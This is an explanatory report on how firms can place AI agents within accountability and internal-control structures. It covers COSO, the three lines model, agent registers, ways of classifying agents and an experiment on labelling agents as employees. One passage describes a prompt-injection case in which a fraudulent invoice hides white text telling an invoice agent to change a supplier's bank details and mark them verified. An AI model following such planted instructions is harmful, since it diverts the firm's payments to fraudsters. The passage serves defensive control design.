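# Placing AI agents inside a firm's accountability structure

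## What accountability means in a firm and what AI agents change

An AI agent is software built on an AI model, usually a large language model, that plans steps and acts on other systems to reach a goal, often without anyone approving each step. Firms now let agents post invoices, issue refunds, change software and route work between departments. The designers of the older control systems around those tasks assumed that a person is responsible for each action, and that a manager can question that person and, if necessary, dismiss them.

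The first example is accounts payable, the part of a finance department that pays suppliers, at an invented manufacturer with invented figures. Before the firm used agents, a clerk compared a $4,800 invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, then entered it in the accounting system. A supervisor with authority up to $10,000 approved it, and someone in treasury released the money. Now an agent does the clerk's work. It reads invoices from a mailbox, matches them to orders, enters them and schedules the payments, and the supervisor approves a daily batch of 300 instead of single invoices. One week a supplier sends the same invoice twice, once numbered "INV-0417" and once "417", and the agent schedules payment for both.

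It is unclear who should answer for the second payment. The clerk has moved to other work. The IT team that set up the agent knows nothing about suppliers' numbering habits and has no say over payments. The supervisor approved the batch, but nothing on the list of 300 lines showed that two of them were for the same debt. Each of these people can honestly give a reasonable explanation of why the loss is someone else's responsibility. This is an accountability gap, an outcome that no one had both the power to prevent and the duty to answer for.

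### Accountability and responsibility

Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences, while responsibility is the duty to carry out a task. In the manufacturer's old process, the clerk was responsible for matching invoices, and the head of accounts payable was accountable for whether the firm paid only what it owed. A manager can hand responsibility to a subordinate, a contractor or an AI agent, but accountability stays with people and legal entities such as companies, because only they can give reasons to a board or a court and face consequences such as losing a bonus, a job or a lawsuit.

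The same split exists in ordinary corporate governance. In a 2020 position paper, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, wrote that the board delegates responsibility and resources to management but remains "ultimately accountable for governance". Official texts do not always distinguish the two words. US securities law, for instance, requires management to state its "responsibility" for financial controls, where "accountability" would be the closer term.

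### How firms hold people to account

Firms rely on several devices at once. The most basic is delegated authority, which sets the decisions an actor may make and the amounts it may commit without asking anyone else. In the United States this has a legal basis in the Securities Exchange Act, which requires that access to assets follow management's "general or specific authorization" and that the firm compare its records with its assets at reasonable intervals (reproduced in the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*, 2019). The supervisor's $10,000 limit works as a general authorization, and a director's signature on one unusual purchase would be a specific one.

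Reporting lines determine who can demand an explanation from whom, up to the board. Separation of duties divides a process so that no single actor can both carry out and conceal an error or fraud. Sanctions range from a poor review or a smaller bonus to the loss of signing authority and dismissal. They have most of their effect before anything goes wrong. For example, a clerk who expects to have to explain a duplicate payment checks more carefully for duplicates.

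The three lines model, which the IIA maintains, sits on top of these. It separates the people who run a process, those who help oversee its risks, and the internal auditors who test independently. In the invoice case, the accounts payable managers are the first line. They own the risk of paying wrongly and design the checks against it. A risk or compliance team, the second line, supplies expertise and challenges the managers' choices. Internal audit, the third line, reports to the board so that the managers it examines cannot hide a finding.

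The IIA's *Statements of Position* page lists a new version of the model, dated 8 July 2026, which replaced the 2020 paper. According to Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, the core structure remains, and internal audit still may not take on management responsibility or decision-making authority. Under the 2020 paper, auditors declined to give assurance on activities they had recently been responsible for. On that principle, an audit team that took charge of building the invoice agent could not then give assurance on it.

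The boundary between management and the risk functions is less firm. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*, the governance writer Norman Marks quotes the new wording, under which second-line roles provide "specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge", and objects that it fits far too many functions. His example is information security, which both operates controls and advises on them. An AI team that configures the invoice agent and then monitors its error rate is in the same position. The IIA's 2020 paper allows one team to hold both first- and second-line roles, but Marks has a point, because a firm cannot tell from the Three Lines Model alone whether that team is checking its own work.

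### The COSO framework and why listed companies use it

Internal control means the processes a firm uses to gain reasonable assurance that its operations, reporting and compliance meet their objectives. The standard account comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint initiative of five accounting, finance and audit associations. COSO published its first framework in 1992 and the current one, *Internal Control — Integrated Framework*, in 2013.

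The framework has five components. The control environment covers the values, structures and incentives that leaders establish. Risk assessment identifies what could go wrong, and control activities are the approvals, reconciliations and other checks that respond to it. Information and communication gets the relevant facts to the people who need them. Monitoring finds out whether the rest still works. Under these components COSO places 17 principles, three of which matter most for agents:

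- **Principle 3:** management establishes structures, reporting lines, and appropriate authorities and responsibilities, with oversight from the board.
- **Principle 5:** the organization holds individuals accountable for their internal control responsibilities.
- **Principle 10:** the organization selects and develops control activities that help bring risks down to acceptable levels.

For the manufacturer, principle 3 governs who may approve a $4,800 invoice, principle 5 governs what happens if that person approves it carelessly, and principle 10 governs which checks the invoice must pass before payment. COSO considers a system effective only if every component and relevant principle is present in the design and functioning in practice, and the components work together. A system with a major deficiency in even one relevant principle therefore cannot be considered effective.

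COSO defines internal control as a process "effected by an entity's board of directors, management, and other personnel", and adds that it depends on what people do at every level as well as on manuals, systems and forms. COSO expressly allows automated control activities, so an agent can perform a check, but under the framework it cannot be the "individual" of principle 5.

COSO also says that controls can give reasonable but not absolute assurance, because people misjudge and make simple errors, managers can override controls, and staff or outsiders can collude to get around them. Most of these weaknesses are human, which reflects the fact that people were doing the work in 2013.

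COSO is a private body, and its framework is not mandatory in itself. Its influence on US listed companies comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) directed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to require an internal control report in each company's annual report. According to the SEC, management states in this report that it is responsible for adequate controls over financial reporting. Internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) is the part of internal control that keeps published accounts reliable.

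According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the SEC's implementing rule, *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003), requires management to base that assessment on a recognized framework from a body that followed due process, including public comment. The rule does not mandate a particular framework, but the SEC said that COSO's qualified. The legal publisher FindLaw notes that the SEC also named a Canadian and a British alternative. Perkins Coie thought at the time that COSO's might be the only realistic choice for domestic companies, and many were already using it.

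So a listed company that lets an agent schedule payments may have to cover the agent in its annual assessment, since unpaid invoices and expenses feed the published accounts. For larger companies, section 404(b) also requires an outside auditor's attestation. In May 2026 the SEC proposed raising the threshold for its largest class of filer from $700 million to $2 billion and exempting every company outside that class from the attestation, as King & Spalding's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Registered Offering Framework and Public Company Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains. Management would still have to make its own yearly assessment, according to Cooley's *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Rules and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* (2026). If the rules were adopted, more companies would assess the controls around their agents without an outside auditor's attestation.

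### Two guidance documents from 2026

On 23 February 2026, COSO published guidance on generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text, images or code. A firm can depart from this guidance and still have effective internal control. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) stresses that the guidance is neither a new control framework nor an update to COSO's 2013 Framework, and COSO stated in 2013 that no later guidance would take precedence over that Framework.

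In the guidance, Emett, Eulerich and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*, apply the existing 17 principles and sort the technology's uses into eight capability types:

1. extracting data
2. transforming data
3. processing and reconciling transactions
4. orchestrating workflows
5. producing forecasts and judgments
6. monitoring for anomalies
7. retrieving and summarizing knowledge
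8. working with people through chat

Agents appear under workflow orchestration, where they "coordinate and perform multi-step tasks with minimal human input". For example, an agent might pull ledger data, run reconciliations, assign follow-up tasks, escalate exceptions and compile the package for review. The manufacturer's invoice agent fits at least three of the types, because it extracts data from documents, processes transactions and runs a workflow. KPMG warns that a firm that looks at only one capability in such a process can miss risks, including those that arise in the handover from one step to the next.

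Singapore has a voluntary governance framework specifically for AI agents, written by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. The country's digital ministry announced it at Davos on 22 January (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, with changes that drew on feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) states clearly that the organisations that deploy agents, and the humans who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do.

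Both documents collect what practitioners currently think works. Emett and colleagues call their examples illustrative, and IMDA calls its framework a living document. The documents are good evidence of what a careful firm would now consider, but weaker evidence that any given control prevents losses.

### What agents change

Firms used software to post transactions long before language models. Many run robotic process automation (RPA) bots, which imitate a person's clicks and keystrokes according to fixed rules. COSO issued separate guidance for these bots, and Emett and colleagues present their work as its successor. Like agents, bots cannot bear consequences, but they cause less trouble for accountability because somebody wrote their rules. If a bot pays an invoice twice, an investigator can open the script, find the missing check and ask who approved it. If an agent pays twice because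 it treated "INV-0417" and "417" as different debts, there may be no faulty rule to find. Someone chose the model and wrote its instructions, but nobody decided how it should treat those two invoice numbers.

| | Employee | Rule-based bot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect of a sanction | Affects conduct | No effect | No hold that a firm can rely on |
| Same invoice, second time | Usually the same treatment, with lapses | Same treatment until someone edits the rules | Treatment can differ |
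| Pace | Colleagues can keep up | Faster than review | Faster than review |
| Adding another | Recruitment and training | Quick to copy, but new tasks need new rules | Quick to copy, and written instructions can redirect it |
| Stray text in a document | Reads it as information, though fraudsters do fool people | Ignores what its rules do not cover | May act on it as an instruction |

A firm can correct an agent, restrict it or switch it off, but no firm should count on the prospect of these measures to make the agent more careful with tomorrow's invoices. Developers train models with rewards and penalties, but this mostly happens before the firm buys the agent. It shapes a general tendency and leaves nobody to answer for a particular payment to a supplier. Emett and colleagues, applying principle 5, therefore direct the consequences at people. They want firms to set and announce penalties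 for misuse and for negligent oversight. These penalties only work if the person facing them could have done something about the error, so the guidance asks for a named owner who has the authority to change the system and is accountable for its results.

Variation from run to run weakens what a firm can learn from checking an agent's work. A language model generates its output piece by piece from probabilities, often with some randomness in the selection, so it can assign two different accounting codes to the same invoice on two passes. Its output can also change when a vendor updates the model, a colleague rewords the instructions, or a data source changes. When a tester confirms that a bot handles a credit note correctly, the result holds until someone alters the bot or the systems it works on. The same test on an agent supports only an estimate of how often it handles credit notes correctly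 under that day's configuration. Emett and colleagues conclude that controls should treat outputs as claims that need validation.

Some failures don't come from randomness. In one of their example cases, an accounting team used generative AI to record expected expenses from past invoice patterns. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the system missed the change and didn't record the month's expense, which staff found only when they compared actual figures with expected ones at month-end. A crude fixed rule could have failed in the same way, but the accountants could have read the rule beforehand and seen that it assumed monthly bills.

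An agent works faster than a person, so at the same error rate it makes more mistakes before anyone checks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a clerk handles 60 invoices a day and an agent 600, that each gets 1 percent wrong, and that a reviewer examines the work every five days. The reviewer finds three bad invoices from the clerk and 30 from the agent, and the firm has already paid some of them. IMDA counts payments among the irreversible actions that call for human approval. It also concedes that people who must constantly approve actions grow numb to alerts and fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. Mistakes can also affect later steps. In IMDA's example, a made-up stock figure leads other steps in a supply chain to order far too much or too little.

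Agents are also easy to copy. Hiring a second clerk takes a budget, interviews and some weeks of training, and each step identifies a manager as responsible for the decision. Setting up a second agent may take only an afternoon and require no one's permission. Emett and colleagues list this low barrier to entry among the basic traits of generative AI and warn of "shadow AI", systems that staff run outside formal IT oversight. IMDA calls the later stage, when agents multiply without central management, agent sprawl. Copies also share their faults. Ten copies of the invoice agent, with the same model and instructions, are likely to mishandle the same odd invoice number, whereas ten clerks tend to make different mistakes and may catch one another's.

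The last difference, which has the least precedent in older office software, is that an agent receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and the model has no fully reliable way to keep the two apart. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in something the agent will read. A fraudster might send the manufacturer a PDF invoice that includes, in tiny white type, a claim that the supplier has changed banks and an instruction to update the account number and mark the change as verified. A clerk would not see this text, and a bot that copies only the amount and date fields would skip it. The agent reads the whole document and may follow the instruction if its permissions let it edit supplier records. People also fall for fake bank-change letters, but a deceived clerk can be suspicious the next time and can tell an investigator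 what the letter looked like, whereas the agent may leave only a record that it "verified" the new account.

This undermines the firm's delegation of authority. The manufacturer had carefully decided who could commit it to a payment and up to what amount. Once an agent with payment rights reads the mailbox, anyone who can send an invoice can try to use the agent's authority to get paid.

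## Deciding whether the agent is treated as a tool, an employee, an account or a model

When the manufacturer discovers that its agent has paid an invoice twice, who investigates depends largely on how the firm classifies the agent. The four main classifications are a tool that an employee uses, a privileged account that security staff control, a model under a bank's rules for statistical models, and a "digital employee" with a place on the organization chart. Each classification puts a different department in charge, and each department tends to look for the kind of failure it already knows.

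| Agent treated as | Who investigates | Likely conclusion | Likely to go unexamined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The supervisor's manager | The supervisor approved a bad batch | Whether anyone could have spotted the match in a list of 300 lines |
| Account | Security staff | The agent stayed within its permissions | Whether the firm owed the money |
| Model | A validation team, in a bank | The error rate is, or is not, tolerable | Who could have stopped this payment |
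| Employee | The agent's line manager, perhaps with HR | The agent performed badly | Who chose its instructions and checks |

### A tool that an employee uses

A firm that treats an agent as a tool manages it like a spreadsheet or search engine. The department that uses it is in charge of it, IT approves the software, and the usual controls for office software apply: an acceptable-use policy, some training, and a rule that whoever relies on the output is responsible for it. That rule works well when a person starts each task and reads the result. If an analyst has an AI system draft a budget and then sends it to the finance director, she is responsible for it, and everyone knows whom to ask about a mistake.

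The manufacturer's invoice agent has no such user, because it starts work whenever an email arrives. The supervisor who approves the daily batch comes closest, but she never gave the agent a task and cannot change its instructions. The rule for tool users would therefore make her accountable for an agent she doesn't control.

Other agents take instructions from several users. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), a study of agents in workplace teams, contrasts ordinary software, where one user directs a passive program, with a team's agent, which may face overlapping chains of command. Suppose treasury wants to hold every payment until its due date, while accounts payable wants to pay early and collect discounts. If both can instruct the agent, identifying its users will not show who decided to pay a given supplier on a given day.

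### An account that security staff control

A privileged account is a login with rights that ordinary users lack, such as posting to the ledger or changing supplier records. Security staff already manage such accounts for administrators and for software that runs unattended. They can control an agent the same way, by giving it its own credential and only the permissions its work needs, logging its actions, reviewing its access periodically, and keeping a way to cut it off immediately. Vendors have begun to sell these controls. OpenAI's Frontier platform, for example, gives each agent a unique identity, defined permissions and guardrails, according to PYMNTS's *Productivity Gains Rise When Companies Pair AI Agents With Strong Oversight*.

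Treating the agent as an account is the most useful of the four views when a fraudulent invoice contains a hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank details. If the agent's account cannot edit supplier records, the agent cannot make the change, however the model responds to the instruction.

Treating the agent as an account does little about the duplicate payment. The agent had permission to read both invoices, enter them and schedule both payments, so the log shows only authorized actions and nothing that would raise an alarm. A security analyst has no reason to know that "INV-0417" and "417" refer to the same debt, and probably couldn't hold the payment if she did. Someone in the business still has to decide what the agent should do with its permissions and check the results.

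### A model under a bank's model-risk rules

Banks use statistical models to score borrowers, estimate losses and detect fraud. Model risk is the danger of losing money because a model is wrong or misused. A specialist team, usually in the second line, keeps an inventory of models, checks whether each one is conceptually sound, and compares its estimates with actual outcomes. A bank might want to put agents through the same process because their behavior varies from run to run, and a model-risk team is used to expressing reliability as an error rate.

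In the United States, however, the official guidance on model risk does not cover agents. On 17 April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, joined the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in replacing guidance from 2011. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. It excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The consultancy Patomak points out in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* that other AI models remain covered. So if a bank's lending agent consults a conventional credit-scoring model, the guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent.

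Even for the models it covers, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The exclusion still does not give banks permission to do nothing. Roval AI's vendor blog post *SR 26-2 lands* (SR 26-2 is the Federal Reserve's number for the guidance) quotes a footnote under which a bank's own risk management "should guide the determination of appropriate governance and controls" for anything outside the guidance. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the agencies left agents out because the technology moves too fast for a fixed framework. The footnote supports that reading, and it also leaves banks to devise the controls themselves. The agencies said they would ask for public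 input on banks' use of generative and agentic AI, and CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned on 9 July.

A bank can voluntarily apply the validation methods to its agents. They might help it estimate, for example, that an agent makes one duplicate payment per 2,000 invoices (an invented figure), and decide whether that rate is acceptable. But they would not settle who may commit the bank to a payment. An agent often takes the action itself, instead of producing something like a credit score for a person to act on.

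### A digital employee on the organization chart

A firm that treats an agent as an employee gives it a name, a job description, a manager and often targets. The line manager is in charge of it, sometimes with HR, and the firm controls it as it would a person, through onboarding, goals and performance reviews.

The Wall Street bank BNY, for example, said in October 2025 that it had more than 100 "digital employees" with performance reviews, human managers, email addresses and logins (Axios, *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"*, 2025). By February 2026 it had 134, alongside roughly 48,100 people (InvestmentNews, *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents*, 2026). Robin Vince, the chief executive, has said that each digital employee reports to a human manager (Business Chief, *BNY CEO*).

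BNY calls its agents "digital employees" but also controls them as accounts and software. Each instance of an agent works in one narrowly defined team so that it cannot reach too much information, which is an account control, according to Finextra's *BNY to give AI-powered 'digital employees' their own emails*. The agent for clients' payment inquiries is handled as closely supervised software. It pulls records from several systems, drafts a reply and queues it for a human manager to review, according to Microsoft's *The making of a Frontier Firm*, a supplier's story about its customer.

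In July 2024, the software company Lattice announced that it would keep personnel records for AI workers, which it said no company had done before. According to Every's *What happens when AI joins the org chart*, its chief executive, Sarah Franklin, said that these workers would go through onboarding and training and have goals and managers like anyone else. After a public backlash, Lattice, which had laid off 15 percent of its human staff, withdrew some of the AI workers' "rights", according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*. The episode is evidence of how badly people can take the idea of AI employees, but it is little evidence about control, since the reported reason for the retreat was public anger and not an agent's mistake.

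The case for treating an agent as an employee is stronger than Lattice's experience suggests. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical accounts payable agent called Heath Ledger, which resembles the manufacturer's. It has a job title, a job description and monthly performance reviews, and the finance team's workflow chart shows it as responsible for invoice intake and routing. Colleagues reach it through a single channel, such as a shared inbox. It can schedule an invoice for the next payment run, but a manager must approve the payment before any money leaves.

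If the manufacturer had set up its agent this way, treasury would have known where to send a complaint about the second payment. The job description would have made clear whether the agent was supposed to catch duplicates, and a monthly count of them would have alerted a manager to the problem. The arrangement would also have stayed in place after the clerk moved to other work. And if every new agent needed an approved position, staff could not copy agents as freely, which would slow the agent sprawl that IMDA warns about.

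All of these benefits come from writing down a role, a measure and a contact. A firm can do that for equipment without calling it an employee, as when it gives a delivery van a logbook, a service schedule and a responsible manager. Calling an agent an "employee" adds the expectation that it can itself answer for mistakes. One manager's comments to Wiles and colleagues leave nobody accountable. The manager said that nobody was going to give the AI a low performance review or withhold its bonus, and went on: "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology."

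*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts human management structures as a reasonable starting point for agents but notes that those structures rely on human constraints and assumptions that agents may not share.

### How the label affects checking

Emma Wiles of Boston University and three researchers at Boston Consulting Group's Henderson Institute ran an experiment on whether the label alone changes how carefully people check the work. They first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in HR and finance. Thirty-one percent said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 percent said their company lists AI agents on its organization chart or on a "work chart" that combines people and AI. The 23 percent is a poor guide to firms in general, because the team recruited through a professional expert network and about four in five respondents used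 language models at least weekly.

About a week later, in January 2026, 857 of them returned for the experiment. The team dropped 44 who failed an attention check and analyzed the remaining 813. Each manager had 20 minutes to review as many as possible of five documents with planted errors, which were budget documents for finance managers and job descriptions for HR managers. Everyone in a field saw the same documents, and only the stated origin varied, at random:

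- **AI tool:** the manager had used an AI tool to draft the documents.
- **AI employee:** the drafts came from "ALEX-3", an AI employee that had been the manager's direct report for six months and appeared on the department's chart.
- **Human employee:** the drafts came from "Alex", a recent hire with the same six months and the same place on the chart.

The main measure of accuracy was the F1 score, which combines precision *P*, the share of flagged passages that really are errors, with recall *R*, the share of planted errors that the manager flags:

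$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In a hypothetical case, a manager flags ten passages in documents that contain 17 errors, and seven of the flags are correct. The manager's precision is 0.70, recall is 0.41 and F1 is 0.52.

Managers could also request a further reviewer. The researchers expected most to say yes if nothing was at stake, so they planned a second version of the question with stakes. Nearly all managers did say yes to the version without stakes. In the other version, managers who asked for help gained reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost tickets if they had caught more. Finally, each manager divided 100 points of accountability among themselves, their team, the AI system and the organization's leaders.

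The next table uses figures from the March 2026 draft by Wiles and colleagues. It shows the effect, in percentage points, of labeling the AI an employee rather than a tool, with the average under the tool label in brackets.

| Outcome | All managers | Firms without agents on charts | Firms with agents on charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | −0.4 (48) | +1.5 (49) | −6.9 (44) |
| Share of planted errors caught (recall) | −0.4 (41) | +1.5 (42) | −7.1 (37) |
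| Requests for further review, with stakes | +2.6 (46) | −3.1 (45) | +22.1 (50) |
| Accountability given to self | −1.7 (59) | +0.5 (62) | −9.3 (51) |
| Accountability given to the AI system | +3.2 (14) | +1.7 (12) | +8.4 (19) |

Across the full sample, the team found no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. Among managers whose firms already list agents on org charts, the AI-employee label cut accuracy by 7 points, or 16 percent, and raised requests for further review by 22 points, or 44 percent. The human label produced no such fall in accuracy, so the word "employee" cannot fully explain the drop. A July 2026 version of the paper, newly subtitled *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, still reports a drop of about 16 percent in error detection, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*.

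Press reports often give 18 percent instead. A summary on BCG's site, *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, reports 18 percent fewer errors identified and does not mention the subgroup. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, applies the same number to people in general. Neither explains where it comes from. Based on the published figures, I think it most likely refers to recall, since "fewer errors caught" describes recall rather than F1, and a fall of 7.1 points from 37 is about 19 percent.

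 The number can only describe the subgroup in any case, because recall barely moved in the full sample.

Wiles speculates that managers feel answerable for a human subordinate's mistakes and for a tool's output, but see an AI employee's mistakes as a problem for the tech team or the executives who wanted it. Her comments appeared in a New York Times report, which The Star reprinted as *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026). The shift in accountability fits this explanation, but it has the weakest statistical support of the results. The difference between the two groups of managers is significant at the 10 percent level for accountability, compared with 5 percent for accuracy and 1 percent for review requests.

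Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg that the extra review requests were "passing the buck". The draft's appendix suggests they were more sensible than that. In firms with agents on their organization charts, the AI-employee label made requests match need more closely, as managers who had missed most of the errors were more likely to ask for help. The closer match is partly arithmetic, because these managers caught only about 30 percent of the errors on average and asking was usually the right decision. A firm would prefer that managers find the errors themselves, but asking for help is still better than confidently approving a bad document.

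### What the experiment can show about real firms

The team randomly assigned the label, but firms had decided for themselves whether to list agents on the chart. Those that did were different in other ways. For example, 31 percent of their managers worked in companies with more than 10,000 employees, compared with 17 percent of the other managers. Wiles and colleagues found that none of daily AI use, the technology industry or company size accounted for the pattern, but something they did not measure might. Perhaps managers in firms that list agents have worked with agents that rarely make mistakes, and have learned to check less. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the employee label weakens checking among managers in such firms, but it cannot show that putting an agent on a chart causes this effect.

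The subgroup is also small, with only about 60 managers per label if it made up 23 percent of the 813. The public part of the study's registration, Bedard (2026), *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, lists error detection and escalation among the main outcomes but mentions no subgroup by organization chart. The full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers planned this comparison or found it afterwards. The researchers did ask about charts before the experiment began, and it is plausible to expect the effect in this subgroup because "AI employee" means more to someone whose firm already uses the idea. The direction of the effect seems believable, but the 16 percent figure could easily shrink in a repeat with more managers.

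The experiment's result could shift in either direction in real work. Managers may check more carefully when they stand to lose a bonus rather than tickets, but less carefully after approving months of clean batches, because of automation bias. *Creating AI Coworkers*, a field experiment registered by Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2026), will follow employees of a large consulting firm as they build AI coworkers trained on their own knowledge. It varies the rewards for building the coworkers, not the name the firm gives them, so it won't directly answer this question either.

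The March draft found no effect of the experiment on managers' worries about their jobs, though some coverage reports one. Rogelberg, for example, writes that managers in the AI-employee group reported more concern about AI replacing them. In the draft's survey, managers whose leaders described AI as a teammate or employee were more worried about their jobs, but that correlation could have other causes.

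For a firm designing controls, the average share of errors caught matters more than the label. Managers who thought they were checking a tool's work caught only 41 percent of the planted errors, partly because their time was limited. Renaming agents addresses the smaller part of the problem if a hurried human review remains the main safeguard.

### Choosing a classification

A firm can combine the four views. Security staff can run the agent's account, someone with statistical skills can measure its error rate, and a manager can write its job description. Because none of this determines who is accountable, the firm also needs a rule that an agent may appear on the organization chart only as an asset under a named person.

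This is close to what the researchers recommend. Kropp told Rogelberg that they do not oppose listing or naming agents, provided firms manage the change in behavior that follows. Wiles told HCAMag that a person should own every agent and be responsible when it does something wrong. The draft adds minimum standards for reviewing high-stakes work. The experiment did not test any of these remedies, and the main argument for them is that an agent cannot bear consequences.

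At the manufacturer, the chart would show the head of accounts payable, with "invoice-matching agent" beneath her in a different shape from the boxes for staff. The entry would list the agent's tasks, its monthly count of duplicates and an address for complaints. She would need the power to pause the agent and change its checks, since otherwise she would be accountable for an agent she couldn't control. The firm should also be careful how it talks about errors. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass quotes a manager describing how colleagues discuss errors by an agent called Kevin, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" The manufacturer would do better to ask why accounts payable paid the same invoice twice.

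If one person starts each task and checks each result before it takes effect, the firm can treat the agent as a tool and leave it off the chart. That person answers for the work. An agent that acts without that check, or takes instructions from several people, should be on the chart under someone's name.

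## Registering each agent and naming the person who answers for it

The head of accounts payable answers for the invoice agent, but the manufacturer also needs to know which other agents it has, which agent took a particular action, and who takes over when an owner leaves. An agent register, or inventory, records this information. Each entry links one agent to an account that no other agent uses and to a named owner, who answers for the agent's purpose, limits and results.

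To build the register, the firm finds its agents, gives each one an identity, records whether it acts for itself or for a user, names an owner, and plans for that owner's departure.

### Finding the agents

Large firms may have more agents than their managers expect. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) told investors that customers had registered nearly 40 million agents in Agent 365, its product for managing them, two months after launch. It said these customers were "tens of thousands" of companies, which implies an average of between 400 and 2,000 agents each. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results* (2026) questions how many of these agents do useful work. Idle agents still belong in a register, because they may keep their access to the firm's systems after everyone has forgotten them.

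Other published numbers are less useful. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) gives the ratio of machine identities to human ones as more than 80 to 1 in one passage and as high as 144 to 1 in another. The counts include devices, service accounts and the tokens programs use to reach one another, so the ratios don't show how many agents a firm has or how many lack an owner.

The search usually starts in the identity directory, the system that holds a firm's logins. In Entra, Microsoft's directory, any employee with an ordinary account can see the list of agent identities, with each one's status, permissions and responsible people, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*. The list can be incomplete. Agents from Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, receive an agent identity automatically once the feature is on, according to Microsoft's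 *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio*. Older ones may still use a different kind of registration, and agents from the simpler Agent Builder have neither. Microsoft began moving the older Copilot Studio agents to the new identities automatically in September 2026, according to Entradiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation.

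The hardest agents to find are those that use a person's login. Suppose a clerk at the manufacturer subscribes to a browser agent with her own credit card and lets it sign in to the accounting system as her. The directory shows no agent, and every entry the agent posts carries the clerk's name. The firm has to ask people what they use and look for indirect signs, such as expense claims for AI subscriptions, connections from the accounting system to unfamiliar services, or 400 entries posted from a clerk's account between two and three in the morning.

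Staff are less likely to answer honestly if they expect to lose a useful agent or get into trouble. Microsoft warns that disabling every agent identity can push teams toward less transparent accounts, and a blanket ban on homemade agents would probably have a similar effect. The manufacturer could give staff a month to declare their agents without penalty, move the useful ones to proper accounts, and then enforce its rules against undeclared agents.

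A sensible threshold is to require a full register entry for any agent that has its own credential, or that can change a record, send a message outside the firm or move money before a person has checked the result. Not every chat assistant will need one.

### Giving each agent its own identity

Singapore's framework has four tests for an agent's identity. According to IMDA, it should be:

1. **Unique:** the agent has its own identity, which other systems can verify cryptographically.
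2. **Accounted for:** the firm ties that identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department.
3. **Differentiated by capacity:** records show whether the agent acted independently or on behalf of a particular user.
4. **Centrally catalogued:** one system issues and tracks all agent identities and their permissions, so that the firm can spot anomalies and remove identities it no longer needs.

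The second test is too loose to establish accountability on its own. A supervising agent cannot answer for anything, and a department answers only through the person who runs it. A firm that ties an agent to "Finance" still has to decide who in Finance will explain a bad payment. The register should therefore have a field for a person, even if the technical system accepts a department or another agent.

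Shared credentials fail the first test. Suppose the manufacturer runs three agents under one login called "AP-automation", one to match invoices, one to update supplier records, and one to send payment reminders. If a supplier's bank account number changes, the log shows only that AP-automation changed it. The investigator can't tell which agent read the fraudulent letter. She also can't cut off the compromised agent without stopping the other two, so it keeps running while people argue about late invoices.

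A product may also make agents share an identity by default. According to Microsoft, agents in the same project in Foundry, its platform for developers, share one identity until someone publishes them, and each published agent gets its own. Sharing may be reasonable for drafts that can reach only test data, but a firm should make sure that no unpublished agent is already doing real work.

The third test matters because the same agent can act on its own or for a user. The invoice agent acts on its own when an email arrives. When a treasury analyst asks it to move a payment from Friday to Monday, it acts for her, and the record should show both the agent and the analyst. Otherwise the head of accounts payable may have to answer for a colleague's request. The distinction can also affect which controls apply. Entradiff reports that Microsoft's access policies for agent identities do not cover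 work an agent does on behalf of a user, because the system treats the user as the one seeking access. An administrator who writes a policy for the invoice agent might wrongly assume that it also covers the analyst's request.

Agents that create sub-agents are harder to trace. Suppose the invoice agent receives a 90-page invoice and starts three temporary agents, one to read the line items, one to check the contract and one to query the supplier's website. They finish in under a minute. If all three used the parent's credential, their actions appear in the log as the work of one agent. If one of them picked up a false price from the website, the investigator has to work out which one from whatever text they left behind.

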